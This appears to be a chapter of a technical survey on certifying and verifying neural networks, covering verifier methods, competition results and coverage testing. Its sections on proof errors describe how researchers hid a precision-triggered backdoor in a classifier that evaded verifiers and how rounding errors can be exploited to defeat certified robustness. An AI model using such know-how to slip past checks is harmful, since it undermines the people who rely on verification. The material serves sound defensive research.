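Aircraft programmers write code in C, which a compiler translates into instructions for the computer. Under DO-178C, a proof about the C code does not count for the translated program unless the compilation is certified as well. Urban and Miné describe how three tools together cover both the code and its compilation. Frama-C proves that individual functions meet their written contracts, assuming the code is free of certain errors, such as arithmetic overflow. Astrée proves that those errors cannot occur. CompCert,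 a compiler with a computer-checked proof, guarantees that the translation preserves the program's behaviour as long as the C code has no undefined behaviour, and Astrée also proves that it has none.

Machine learning has no comparable chain of proofs. A proof of local robustness starts from the finished weights, so it cannot show whether the training data was incomplete or mislabelled.

The programs that prepare data are ordinary software, so formal methods could in principle apply to them. But developers often treat them as disposable and test them poorly. Mistakes are also hard to notice because the final result can still look plausible. Urban and Miné found only two methods for data preparation, at least one of which Urban co-developed. That one detects input data that a program never uses, such as when a loop accidentally skips the last rows of a table. The other infers what a program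 assumes about its input. Urban and Miné would also like methods that detect duplicated data and trace where data came from.

The formal methods for training that Urban and Miné found all aim to make the finished model more robust to small perturbations. A "yes" under "training process" mostly means the same for Huang and colleagues and for Tambon and colleagues. Such robustness is a property of the resulting network rather than of the training process. Urban and Miné know of no work with broader goals, and suggest, for example, verifying how a model's behaviour on chosen inputs changes during training. They also note that training is highly non-deterministic, which fits badly with the predictability that safety-critical industries expect.

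Their other addition is fairness, which they define for networks that classify people from tables of data, such as credit applications. The user marks some inputs as sensitive, for instance sex or ethnicity. The network is fair in this sense if

f gives x and x′ the same label whenever x and x′ differ only in the sensitive inputs

Urban and Miné call this a form of global robustness, since it applies to every possible input, not only those near one example. The main weakness of local robustness is its assumption that a person would give every picture in a ball the same label. This form doesn't need that assumption, because the user has listed exactly which input features must make no difference.

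A network could meet this definition and still discriminate by using an input, such as a postcode, that correlates with a sensitive one. The definition is also slow to check. Urban and others built a tool called Libra that finds the parts of the input space where the sensitive inputs change the label. For a network with only 20 hidden units, checking the full input space can take a few days. For one with 1,280 hidden units, the tool needed about three hours to check a fraction of the space.

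### A systematic review and its categories

Tambon and colleagues define certification as written confirmation from an independent body that a product meets its requirements. They say that no method exists yet for certifying machine learning in this way, so they count any work as certification research if it addresses what the requirements should be, how to meet them, or how the independent body should check them.

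They sort the research into robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning and "direct certification", their name for proposals that cover the whole process. Their robustness category is much broader than the main survey's. It covers distribution shift in general, such as a change from sunny to rainy weather, and includes adversarial examples as one case.

Uncertainty estimates are meant to show when a network is likely to be wrong, so that a backup can take over. In one common technique, engineers run the same input through the network many times, switching off a different random set of units each time. If the answers vary widely, the training data probably contained too little information to settle the case.

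There is no true value to compare such an estimate with, so researchers judge it by whether it predicts mistakes. One measure is the remaining error rate, the share of all inputs on which the network is both confident and wrong. If a network mislabels 50 of 1,000 pictures but is confident about only 10 of those 50, its remaining error rate is 1%. An authority would find this figure useful, but it describes only those 1,000 pictures, and the rate could be much higher on other kinds of pictures.

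Unlike most of the others, Tambon and colleagues explain exactly how they found the papers they reviewed. They searched seven databases for work published between January 2015 and September 2020.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 13,464 |
| After a first filter on Google Scholar results and removal of duplicates | 2,914 |
| After two people checked the remaining Google Scholar titles and abstracts | 1,463 |
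| After two people applied the selection criteria | 249 |
| After full reading and quality scoring | 213 |
| After adding four papers found through references | 217 |

An early keyword search by Tambon and colleagues returned an irrelevant thesis because its author had written "I certify that this thesis has been written by me". They therefore searched only titles, abstracts and keywords where they could. The four papers added late were about certification, but the keywords had missed them.

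A protocol also leaves a lot of room for judgement. The two reviewers applied the selection criteria to the 1,463 papers and disagreed about 300. They settled these cases in meetings and accepted 86, more than a third of the 249 papers that passed this stage. Another pair of reviewers might have chosen a noticeably different collection.

The collection supports some findings that a less systematic survey could not. Only 14 of the 217 papers propose a direct certification technique, and these contain few or no detailed case studies. Nearly three-quarters of the papers use neural networks. Only about a fifth of the datasets come from driving or aviation, even though the review is about transport. The most common datasets are standard collections of digits, small pictures and photographs.

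Other findings may partly reflect the search terms. Tambon and colleagues notice a lack of language datasets and suggest that language processing has few safety-critical uses. But they restricted their search to transport with terms such as "automotive", "pilot" and "avionic", so they were unlikely to find many papers on language.

### What an expert survey is good for

Huang and colleagues state no search terms, databases or selection rules. Neither do Leofante, Xiang, Hains, Urban or their co-authors. They wrote about the work they knew and considered important, including their own.

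This affects the categories as well as the choice of papers. For example, the main survey has a class for methods that steadily tighten bounds, and its own authors contributed to all five papers in that class. Urban and Miné don't use this class. They put one of the five methods with those that use logical solvers and another with those that use global optimisation. Likewise, a co-author of the survey by Leofante and colleagues led the only paper in its equivalence column, and Urban helped develop the method behind Urban and Miné's entry on fairness.

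So the size of a category in these surveys is not a reliable measure of its importance. On the other hand, fairness might not have appeared in the table if Urban had not worked on it. Experts can draw attention to a promising idea when only one paper exists about it.

Claims about trends are less reliable. Hains and colleagues counted sixteen relevant publications in 2017 and nine in 2018, and described a "relative slowdown". Tambon and colleagues found that the number of papers kept rising after 2017. The two groups counted somewhat different things, but the slowdown probably reflects which papers Hains and colleagues happened to find. Xiang and colleagues summarise the same paper on industrial control in two separate paragraphs, a repetition that a list of selected papers would have made easy to spot.

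The expert surveys are usually better for learning how the methods work. Huang and colleagues express four properties in one notation and show how to derive one from another. Urban and Miné explain dozens of verifiers and compare their speed and precision. Tambon and colleagues cover so many papers that they often give each only a sentence or two.

Reviewers who follow a search protocol can still have a stake in what they recommend. The DEEL project, which supported Tambon and colleagues, had aerospace companies such as Thales and Bombardier as partners. Tambon and colleagues recommend closer cooperation between universities and industry, and they name DEEL as an example to encourage.

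A systematic review can show what research is missing, especially if it starts from a list of what regulators require. Zhang and Li retrieved 950 papers from six digital libraries, selected 83 published between 2011 and 2018, and compared them with nine properties from IEC 61508-3, the software part of an international standard for safety-critical electronics. Correctness, completeness, freedom from intrinsic faults and fault tolerance had received the most attention. Few researchers had worked on repeatability, and none of the 83 papers dealt with defence against common cause failure, in which one fault disables several parts that were meant to back each other up. Two networks trained on the same flawed data could fail in this way. A survey organised around existing methods could easily miss this problem because there were no methods to describe.

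## How is such a property proved, and how large a network can be handled?

Huang and colleagues sort verification methods by the kind of guarantee they give. An exact method determines whether a property holds. A one-sided method computes a bound on some quantity, such as the highest value an output can reach, and proves the property if the bound is good enough. Some methods compute an upper and a lower bound and keep tightening both. Statistical methods give guarantees that hold only with a certain probability.

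A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether a property holds. Exact methods aim for both, while one-sided methods give up completeness for speed.

The toy network can again serve as the example. In the L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around (0, 1), y₁ exceeds y₂ by at least 2.5, so every input has label 1. Most of the difficulty in proving this comes from the middle unit of layer 3, whose total before the ReLU is

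u₃₂ = 3v₂₁ + 6v₂₂ − 5v₂₃

When this unit is on, it adds 12 times its total to y₂. Inside the ball, the total is 17x₁ − 2x₂, which never exceeds −0.1, so the unit stays off. A verifier has to prove this, or something close to it.

### Exact methods

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and others published in 2017, is the best-known exact method in the survey. It searches for a counterexample, here an input in the ball with y₂ > y₁. Each hidden unit gets two variables, u for its total and v for its value after the ReLU. All the relations between these variables are linear except the ReLUs. The simplex algorithm can find values that satisfy a set of linear conditions or show that none exist.

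Reluplex first ignores the ReLUs and solves the linear part. At this stage v₃₂ doesn't have to equal ReLU(u₃₂), so the solver might return the input (0, 1) with u₃₂ = −2 and v₃₂ = 0.5. This gives y₂ = 3 + 12 × 0.5 = 9, which is more than y₁ = 8. But a ReLU turns −2 into 0, so the solver has to change either v₃₂ or u₃₂. If it lowers v₃₂ to 0, y₂ drops back to 3. It can't raise u₃₂ to 0.5, because no input in the ball takes u₃₂ above −0.1.

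If the repairs keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, each of which is purely linear:

- The unit is off, so v₃₂ = 0. Then y₁ − y₂ = 5x₂ − 20x₁, which is at least 2.5 in the ball, so there is no counterexample.
- The unit is on, so 17x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 0. No input in the ball satisfies this.

Neither case has a solution, which proves robustness. At radius 0.12, the second case has a solution at the input (0.12, 0.88), where y₁ = 5.48 and y₂ = 6.84. Reluplex delays splitting as long as possible because n undecided units can lead to 2ⁿ cases.

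Another exact approach hands the whole problem to a solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). Such a solver finds the largest or smallest value of a linear formula under linear conditions, where some variables must be whole numbers. The survey gives an encoding of a ReLU with one extra variable t, which must be 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

v ≥ u, v ≥ 0, v ≤ u + M × t, v ≤ M × (1 − t)

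If t is 0, the first and third conditions force v = u, so the unit is on. If t is 1, the second and fourth force v = 0, so it is off. The solver can then minimise y₁ − y₂ over the ball. A positive minimum proves robustness, and at radius 0.1 the solver would return 2.5. It can also minimise the distance from (0, 1) to an input where y₂ reaches y₁, which gives the maximum safe radius of 29/253 directly.

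M must be chosen carefully. At the input (0, 1), u₃₂ is −2, so the third condition allows v = 0 only if M is at least 2. With M = 1, the encoding would exclude this input from the search, and a solver could miss counterexamples in the same way. Huang and colleagues write that M can be treated as infinity. This is safe in theory but risky in practice, because solvers usually accept a t that is only very close to 0. If t is 0.000001 and M is ten million, v can exceed u by 10. Well-designed tools therefore first compute bounds for each unit and choose the smallest M that is safe.

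### Why exact answers are expensive

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve many other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

The usual proof translates logic puzzles into networks. Suppose that a, b and c are inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The formula

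1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 if "a or b or not c" is true, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute one such formula for each condition in a puzzle and add up the results. The total equals the number of conditions exactly when the input solves the puzzle. A few more units are needed to rule out inputs between 0 and 1, such as a half, which would otherwise count as partly true. A verifier that could always find a suitable input quickly could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly.

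Huang and colleagues report two versions of the result, one that measures the size of the problem by the number of hidden units and one that measures it by the number of inputs. Both concern the worst case. Many real problems are much easier, which is why verification is practical at all, but nobody can tell in advance how long a new one will take.

### One-sided bounds

Interval propagation is the simplest way to bound a network's outputs. It starts with the range of each input and works out a range for each unit, layer by layer, using only the ranges from the layer before. For the ball of radius 0.1 it gives the following:

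| Quantity | Range from intervals | True range |
|---|---|---|
| v₂₁ | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| v₂₃ | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| u₃₁ | 2.6 to 3.8 | 2.7 to 3.7 |
| u₃₂ | −2.3 to 0.2 | −2 to −0.1 |
| u₃₃ | 5.8 to 8.1 | 5.9 to 8 |
| y₁ | 5.8 to 8.1 | 5.9 to 8 |
| y₂ | 2.6 to 6.2 | 2.7 to 3.7 |

The intervals allow y₁ to be as low as 5.8 and y₂ to be as high as 6.2, so the proof fails even though the network is robust. The error starts at u₃₂, whose upper bound of 0.2 combines v₂₁ = 1.4, which requires x₂ = 1, with v₂₃ = 0.8, which requires x₂ = 0.9. No input can meet both requirements, but the intervals don't capture how the units depend on each other. The output weight of 12 then magnifies the error.

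For a ball of radius r slightly above 1/11, the same calculation gives y₁ ≥ 8 − 22r and y₂ ≤ 3 + 8r + 12(22r − 2). The first bound is above the second for r below 29/294, or about 0.099, so intervals narrowly fail to prove the property at r = 0.1.

Zonotopes avoid the problem by keeping track of where each value came from. They belong to abstract interpretation, a theory from the 1970s for analysing programs without running them. Write the inputs as

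x₁ = 0.05 + 0.05e₁ and x₂ = 0.95 + 0.05e₂

where e₁ and e₂ can be anything from −1 to 1. Then

v₂₁ = 1.15 + 0.2e₁ + 0.05e₂

v₂₃ = 0.9 − 0.05e₁ + 0.05e₂

u₃₂ = 3v₂₁ − 5v₂₃ = −1.05 + 0.85e₁ − 0.1e₂

The contributions of e₂ partly cancel, so the computed upper bound on u₃₂ is −1.05 + 0.85 + 0.1 = −0.1, which is its true maximum. Because this bound is negative, the unit is off and the proof succeeds.

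This works perfectly only while every unit is definitely on or definitely off. If u can range from a negative number l to a positive number h, the ReLU bends somewhere in the middle and no single linear formula describes it. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, describe the usual remedy, which is to enclose the ReLU between two straight lines:

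αu ≤ v ≤ h(u − l) / (h − l), for any α from 0 to 1

In the toy network, the middle unit becomes undecided once the radius passes 2/19 (about 0.105). The upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range, and the worst-case input in the ball happens to be the one where u₃₂ is largest. The enclosure therefore loses no precision here, and the method certifies the full safe radius of 29/253.

A real network can have thousands of undecided units, and the gaps between the lines add up from layer to layer. When each ReLU is enclosed separately, no choice of lines can make the bounds tighter than a limit called the convex relaxation barrier. Tools can get past this limit by bounding several units jointly, but that takes much more computation. Shmuel and Katz do this only for a few units that seem likely to matter. On networks that classify handwritten digits, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more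 problems in 17% less time with their change.

The Lipschitz property gives the bound that takes the least computation. Over the whole input square, y₁ − y₂ changes at most 253 times as fast as the input. At (0, 1) the difference is 5, so the label can't change within a distance of 5/253, or about 0.020, of that point. This is better than the 0.011 from the general formula in *Lipschitz Thinking* because it bounds the difference between the outputs directly. However, it applies the steepest slope anywhere in the square to a region that is mostly much flatter.

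| Method | Certified radius around (0, 1) |
|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz constant | 5/253 ≈ 0.020 |
| Intervals | 29/294 ≈ 0.099 |
| Zonotopes or linear bounds | 29/253 ≈ 0.115 |
| Exact methods | 29/253 ≈ 0.115 |

### Bounds that converge

A verifier can also narrow down the answer with lower and upper bounds. Intervals give a lower bound of 0.099 on the safe radius of (0, 1), and the counterexample (0.2, 0.8) gives an upper bound of 0.2. Finding the counterexample (0.12, 0.88) lowers the upper bound to 0.12. If both bounds keep improving, the user can stop when the gap between them is small enough.

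Several of the survey's methods of this kind combine a search with a Lipschitz constant. For example, such a method can divide the ball of radius 0.1 into 25 equal squares and run the network at the centre of each. No point in a square is more than 0.01 from its centre, so with a Lipschitz constant of 253, y₁ − y₂ can be at most 253 × 0.01 = 2.53 lower at that point than at the centre. The smallest difference at any of the 25 centres is 2.75, so the whole ball is safe.

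These methods only need to run the network, so its size hardly matters. Huang and colleagues write that they work with large image classifiers such as VGG16. The number of inputs matters much more. A small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and trying every combination of five values per pixel would take 5⁷⁸⁴ runs, a number with 548 digits. According to the survey, one of these methods, DeepGO, is limited by the number of inputs that may change. For a large image classifier, its guarantee will normally cover changes to a few chosen pixels rather than the whole picture.

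Branch and bound has proved more useful. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole ball that take little compute. If they are inconclusive, it splits the problem into parts and bounds each one, repeating this until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. The survey covers the method in one sentence, which reports the claim by Rudy Bunel and others in 2017 that the MILP and SMT approaches (SMT is the family of logical solvers that includes Reluplex) are special cases of branch and bound.

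Intervals alone cannot prove the toy network safe at radius 0.1, but splitting the range of x₂ once, at 0.95, is enough. With x₂ between 0.9 and 0.95, intervals give y₁ ≥ 5.85 and y₂ ≤ 4.25. With x₂ between 0.95 and 1, they give y₁ ≥ 6.25 and y₂ ≤ 3.8. Both halves are safe because y₁ stays above y₂ in each.

The choice of split matters a great deal. If the verifier had split x₁ instead, the half from 0.05 to 0.1 would still have y₁ ≥ 5.8 and y₂ ≤ 6.15, so it would need further splitting. For images, verifiers usually split on whether a ReLU is on or off, because there are too many pixels to split the range of each one. Much recent progress comes from better rules for choosing the next split and from checking thousands of parts at once on graphics processors.

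### Statistical guarantees and randomized smoothing

The main example in the survey's short section on statistical guarantees is CLEVER, which estimates a Lipschitz constant by measuring the network's slope at random points near the input and fitting a distribution to the steepest slopes. Ian Goodfellow objected that CLEVER produces an estimate of a lower bound, and that this estimate may be too high, so it can't serve as a proof.

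In the toy network at radius 0.11, the middle unit is on in only about 1% of the ball, so a hundred random points would miss that part more than a third of the time. When they did, y₁ − y₂ would appear to change at most 25 times as fast as the input, when the true maximum is 253 times.

Huang and colleagues do not cite randomized smoothing, a much stronger statistical method. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They build a new classifier from the network instead of analysing the network itself. The new classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them, and returns the most common label.

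Suppose that the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the most common label comes up with probability at least p, where p is more than a half. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input within

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

measured by L2. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33.

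The proof is based on the worst case, which is the network that would lose its label fastest as the input moves away. This network's boundary between labels is flat and at right angles to the movement. Even so, its label keeps a majority until the input has moved by σ × Φ⁻¹(p), so the label of any other network keeps a majority for at least that distance.

Near (0, 1), the toy network's boundary is a straight line about 0.128 away in L2 distance. With σ = 0.05, and ignoring the limits on the inputs, the network gives label 1 to about 99.5% of noisy copies, and the formula returns 0.128. In practice we must estimate p from samples. If the samples only support a lower bound of 99% on p, the certified radius falls to 0.116.

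The method can handle a network of any size because it only has to run it. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs with a thousand labels. Their smoothed classifier was correct and certified at an L2 radius of 0.5 on 49% of the test pictures. No exact verifier could have approached this result on networks of that size.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a manufacturer would have to put that classifier in the product and run the network many times for each decision. The certificate can also be wrong, although the user can limit the chance of this. Cohen and his co-authors used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and allowed a 0.1% chance of error.

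The third limitation is the measure of distance. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, and changing all of them by the same amount gives an L2 distance 388 times that amount. An L2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of only about 0.0013, or a third of one brightness step in an ordinary digital picture.

### From ten units to a million

The earliest verifier in the survey, from 2010, handled networks with fewer than 10 hidden units. Huang and colleagues put the limit of the one-sided methods at about 10,000 units, and noted that leading networks had millions. That limit has risen roughly a hundredfold since the survey. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) write in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the best verifiers can now handle more than a million units for properties such as local robustness, but that going beyond a few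 million is still difficult.

α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won the annual VNN-COMP contest in both 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 contest, and Ladner and colleagues report on the 2026 one.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
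| Tools ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Benchmarks in the regular track | 16 | 24 |
| Benchmarks in the extended track | 9 | 6 |
| Regular problems solved by the winner | 2,575 | 3,164 |
| Regular problems solved by the runner-up on that count | 2,437 | 3,108 |

The winner solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the 2026 regular track. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries one attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, still solved 46%.

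These percentages are a poor guide to how a verifier would do on a network chosen for some other reason. Almost a third of the 2026 problems come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units. These networks classify sentences that a language model has already turned into 30 numbers, so the proof does not cover the language model. VGG16 is much larger, with 138 million weights and biases, but it accounts for only 18 problems, and some of those allow just one pixel to change.

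Several benchmarks also use simplified versions of modern networks. The vision transformers are deliberately shallow and narrow, with two or three layers. The object detector is a version of the well-known YOLO network, with most of its body replaced by a much smaller network.

Progress is easy to see, though, on a fixed problem such as ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system consisting of 45 networks with 300 hidden units each. In the first Reluplex checks of its ten properties, individual runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each run.

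For one new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5% of the problems remained unsolved, and for one wide network the share was one in seven. These networks had been trained specifically to be provably robust, and ordinary training usually produces networks that are much harder to verify.

### How a proof can be wrong

Nearly all verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round the result of each step. Huang and colleagues mention that the developers of another tool found several false results from Reluplex, possibly because of rounding.

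Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can produce such errors deliberately. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on MILP, and 32 certified images from each of two standard datasets. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then used the verifier to find the input in the ball that came closest to a wrong label. They randomly changed that input by at most two ten-millionths per pixel, staying within the ball, until rounding errors made the network misclassify it.

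They tried this in 320 cases, using five common ways of computing the same network, and succeeded in 82. With one of the five, a fast method that rounds more heavily, they succeeded in 32 of 64 cases. In each success, the verifier had reported that no such input existed.

Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough, and an attacker who controls the weights can magnify the rounding errors. For an honestly trained network, a small safety margin probably removes most of the danger, but the claim then rests on judgement rather than proof. One-sided methods already have some protection. The verifier CROWN, an ancestor of α,β-CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds couldn't certify borderline cases. Jia and Rinard could fool it only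 by designing a network for the purpose.

Careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't solve the whole problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that a verifier can bound the real-number formula perfectly and still be wrong about the program in the product. The order of additions is one reason. In the usual 64-bit format,

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

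because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has. Graphics processors add numbers in whatever order is fastest, and the order can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of pictures processed at once.

Szász and colleagues used this to build a hidden switch into a digit classifier. They added a unit that computes a sum of this kind, and further units that change the network's answer if the result differs from the expected one. One of their networks labelled 98.11% of test digits correctly when a graphics processor handled ten pictures at a time, and 0.11% when it handled one at a time.

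They then ran eight well-known verifiers on such networks, one of them in three configurations. All the verifiers detected the easiest switch, but none detected the hardest one or the one that reacts to a change between 32-bit and 64-bit precision. The hardest switch never went off in any of the eight environments they tried, so the failure to detect it is partly theoretical, but the precision switch worked as designed.

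Certification exists partly because authorities don't take a supplier's word, so an authority that accepts a proof about the formula would also need evidence about the hardware and software that will run it. This holds even though an attack like this needs a dishonest supplier and no ordinary training run would produce such a switch by accident. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order and precision of every operation in the product, and making the verifier follow the same steps. Jia and Rinard suggest networks whose values are all multiples of a fixed step, so that rounding to the nearest multiple removes the errors.

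One could also verify the program code itself, as engineers do for other software. Manino and colleagues tested this with eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C, the largest with 170,000 weights and biases. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of them, gave an incorrect one for 3%, and left the rest undecided. They could rarely handle more than one layer at a time.

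The errors these tools look for do occur. For example, SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of the ReLU, should never decrease as its input grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when the input rises from 15 to 15.000003.

### Catching the mistakes

Verifiers are large programs and also contain ordinary bugs. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes one that a rival team found in Marabou, which took third place that year. On the vision transformers, Marabou passed part of the problem to Gurobi, a commercial solver, which could report that there were no counterexamples when some should have existed.

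VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but it has become difficult to decide which answers are wrong. In 2025 the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the contest twice. With no tolerance for rounding, they counted 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. With a tolerance of one millionth they counted 495, because more near misses passed as counterexamples, so they counted more of other tools' proofs as wrong. SobolBox, which judges by sampling and does not claim to be sound, made most of the errors both times.

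The 2026 rules are stricter. A counterexample must lie exactly within the allowed inputs, and the organisers run it on a fixed reference system. If its output misses the requirement by at most 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Under these rules α,β-CROWN had one error, while Vibecheck and PyRAT, which came second and third, had none. Agate had 955 errors, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The published counts don't separate false proofs, the only errors that are dangerous for safety, from faulty counterexamples.

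These counts probably miss some false proofs. In most benchmarks nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks include problems with known answers. SAT ReLU consists of 100 logic puzzles turned into networks, half of them solvable. SoundnessBench has counterexamples built into some of its problems, designed to be hard for standard attacks to find. Both can expose a faulty verifier, but a verifier that passes may still have bugs that these problems don't trigger.

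A more thorough remedy is to make the verifier produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a tool that reports that none exists normally supplies no proof. For linear problems, a short proof always exists. In the toy network at radius 0.1, the case with the middle unit off requires 5x₂ − 20x₁ < 0. Multiplying x₂ ≥ 0.9 by 5 and x₁ ≤ 0.1 by 20, then subtracting, gives 5x₂ − 20x₁ ≥ 2.5, a contradiction. The proof of this case is the two multipliers, 5 and 20, and a checker can confirm it with exact fractions. A full proof needs a set of multipliers for every case that the verifier split off, and a large network can have a great many cases.

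Several groups have built verifiers that produce such proofs, and the VNN-COMP organisers aim to require them in the long term. A checked proof would rule out errors in the verifier, including rounding errors in its solver. But the proof would cover only the formula, so the manufacturer would have to show separately that the computer in the car or aircraft computes it closely enough.

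## Can coverage testing stand in for proof?

Testers can handle networks far too large for a verifier, but they need a way to know when to stop, because a network that passes a thousand tests may fail the next one. Software engineers have the same problem and partly address it with coverage criteria such as statement coverage and MC/DC. Huang and colleagues write in their introduction that high coverage suggests a lower chance of undetected bugs, and much of their testing chapter describes attempts to apply this idea to networks.

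### What coverage does for ordinary software

In the survey's example of MC/DC, the decision is true when "a > 3 or b = 0" holds and c is not 4. Four tests are enough to satisfy the criterion:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | False |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | True |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | False |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | True |

Tests 1 and 2 are enough to make each condition, and the decision, both true and false. But all three conditions change between them, so they can't show which one affected the decision. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the condition on a, tests 3 and 4 only in the one on b, and tests 1 and 4 only in the one on c. The decision changes within each of these pairs.

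Suppose the programmer typed b ≠ 0 instead of b = 0. Tests 1 and 2 would still give the right answers, but tests 3 and 4 would give wrong ones. Any suite that satisfies MC/DC would expose this mistake, since the only way to show that b matters is to vary it while a is at most 3 and c is not 4. Such a suite can still miss other mistakes. If the programmer typed a > 2 instead of a > 3, the four tests would reveal it only if test 3 happened to use a value such as a = 3.

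Even in ordinary software, full coverage is not a proof. Coverage is useful in aviation because engineers write the tests from the requirements first and only then measure coverage. If no test has run a certain line, either a test or a requirement is missing or the line serves no purpose, so the engineers know what to fix.

### Criteria for networks

Kexin Pei and others introduced neuron coverage, the share of hidden units that at least one test switches on, in *DeepXplore* (2017). The survey compares it to statement coverage. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the hidden units in three networks. Such figures depend heavily on when a unit counts as on. Pei and others scaled the values in each layer to between 0 and 1 and let the user set a threshold. If any positive total counts as on, full coverage is "too easy to reach", according to Huang's slides,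 *Testing Deep Neural Networks*.

Lei Ma and others proposed finer measures in 2018, which use the lowest and highest value each unit takes on the training data. Multisection coverage divides this range into equal sections and checks how many of them the tests reach. Boundary coverage checks whether the tests push units outside the range. The survey counts only values above the range, while the usual definition, given in *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), also counts values below it. That paper calls the survey's version "strong neuron activation coverage".

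These measures treat every unit separately. Sun, Huang and Kroening adapted MC/DC to networks by looking at pairs, each made up of a unit in one layer and a unit in the next. In the sign-sign version, two tests cover a pair if

- the first unit switches between on and off,
- no other unit in its layer switches, and
- the second unit switches too.

The first unit acts as a condition and the second as the decision. Other versions replace the switch with a sufficiently large change in a unit's value, and the tester decides what is large enough. Safety coverage, the most demanding criterion in the survey, requires a test for every activation pattern, which is infeasible for any network of useful size.

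Surprise coverage, which Jinhan Kim and others proposed in 2018, compares the tests with the training data. Let v(x) be the list of unit values in a chosen layer for the input x, and let x₁ to x_N be the training inputs. Then

surprise(x) = −log( [K(v(x) − v(x₁)) + … + K(v(x) − v(x_N))] / N )

where K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when the difference is zero. An input has low surprise if its unit values resemble those of many training examples, and high surprise if they resemble those of few. The tester divides the scale from 0 to some upper limit into segments and counts how many of them the tests reach. A good suite should therefore contain familiar inputs as well as strange ones.

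### Full coverage of the example network

The toy network shows how little full coverage can guarantee. Take the two tests (0, 1) and (1, 0), which give the hidden units these totals before the ReLU:

| Unit | Total at (0, 1) | Total at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer, unit 1 | 1 | 4 |
| First hidden layer, unit 2 | −2 | 0 |
| First hidden layer, unit 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Second hidden layer, unit 1 | 3 | 8 |
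| Second hidden layer, unit 2 | −2 | 12 |
| Second hidden layer, unit 3 | 8 | −4 |

The survey counts a unit as on if the ReLU leaves its total unchanged, which includes a total of exactly zero. By this rule, unit 2 of the first layer is on at (1, 0), although it outputs zero, and the two tests reach 100% neuron coverage. Huang's slides and *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* require a positive total. Unit 2's total is never positive, so under this stricter rule no set of tests can cover more than five of the six units.

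The network gives label 1 to (0, 1) and label 2 to (1, 0). If those labels are right, both tests pass, but the result doesn't show that the label changes at (0.2, 0.8), only 0.2 away from the first test. Five of the six units are on at that point, a combination that neither test produces.

Sign-sign coverage does no better here. Tests can cover only four of the nine pairs, because by the survey's rule the first unit in each hidden layer is on for every input. The inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.9, 1) and (1, 0.5) cover all four, and only (0, 1) is close to (0.2, 0.8). Moving from (0, 1) to (0.2, 0.8) doesn't switch any unit in the first hidden layer, so comparing those two inputs doesn't count toward coverage. It does count under the version that accepts a change of value in the first layer, but comparing (0, 1) with the distant input (0.9, 1) counts just as much.

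### How tools generate tests

DeepXplore uses gradient search. It needs several networks trained for the same task and an input to which they all give the same label, c. The tool picks one of the networks and a unit that is still off, then repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that most increases

(sum of the other networks' confidence in c) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in c) + λ₂ × (the unit's value)

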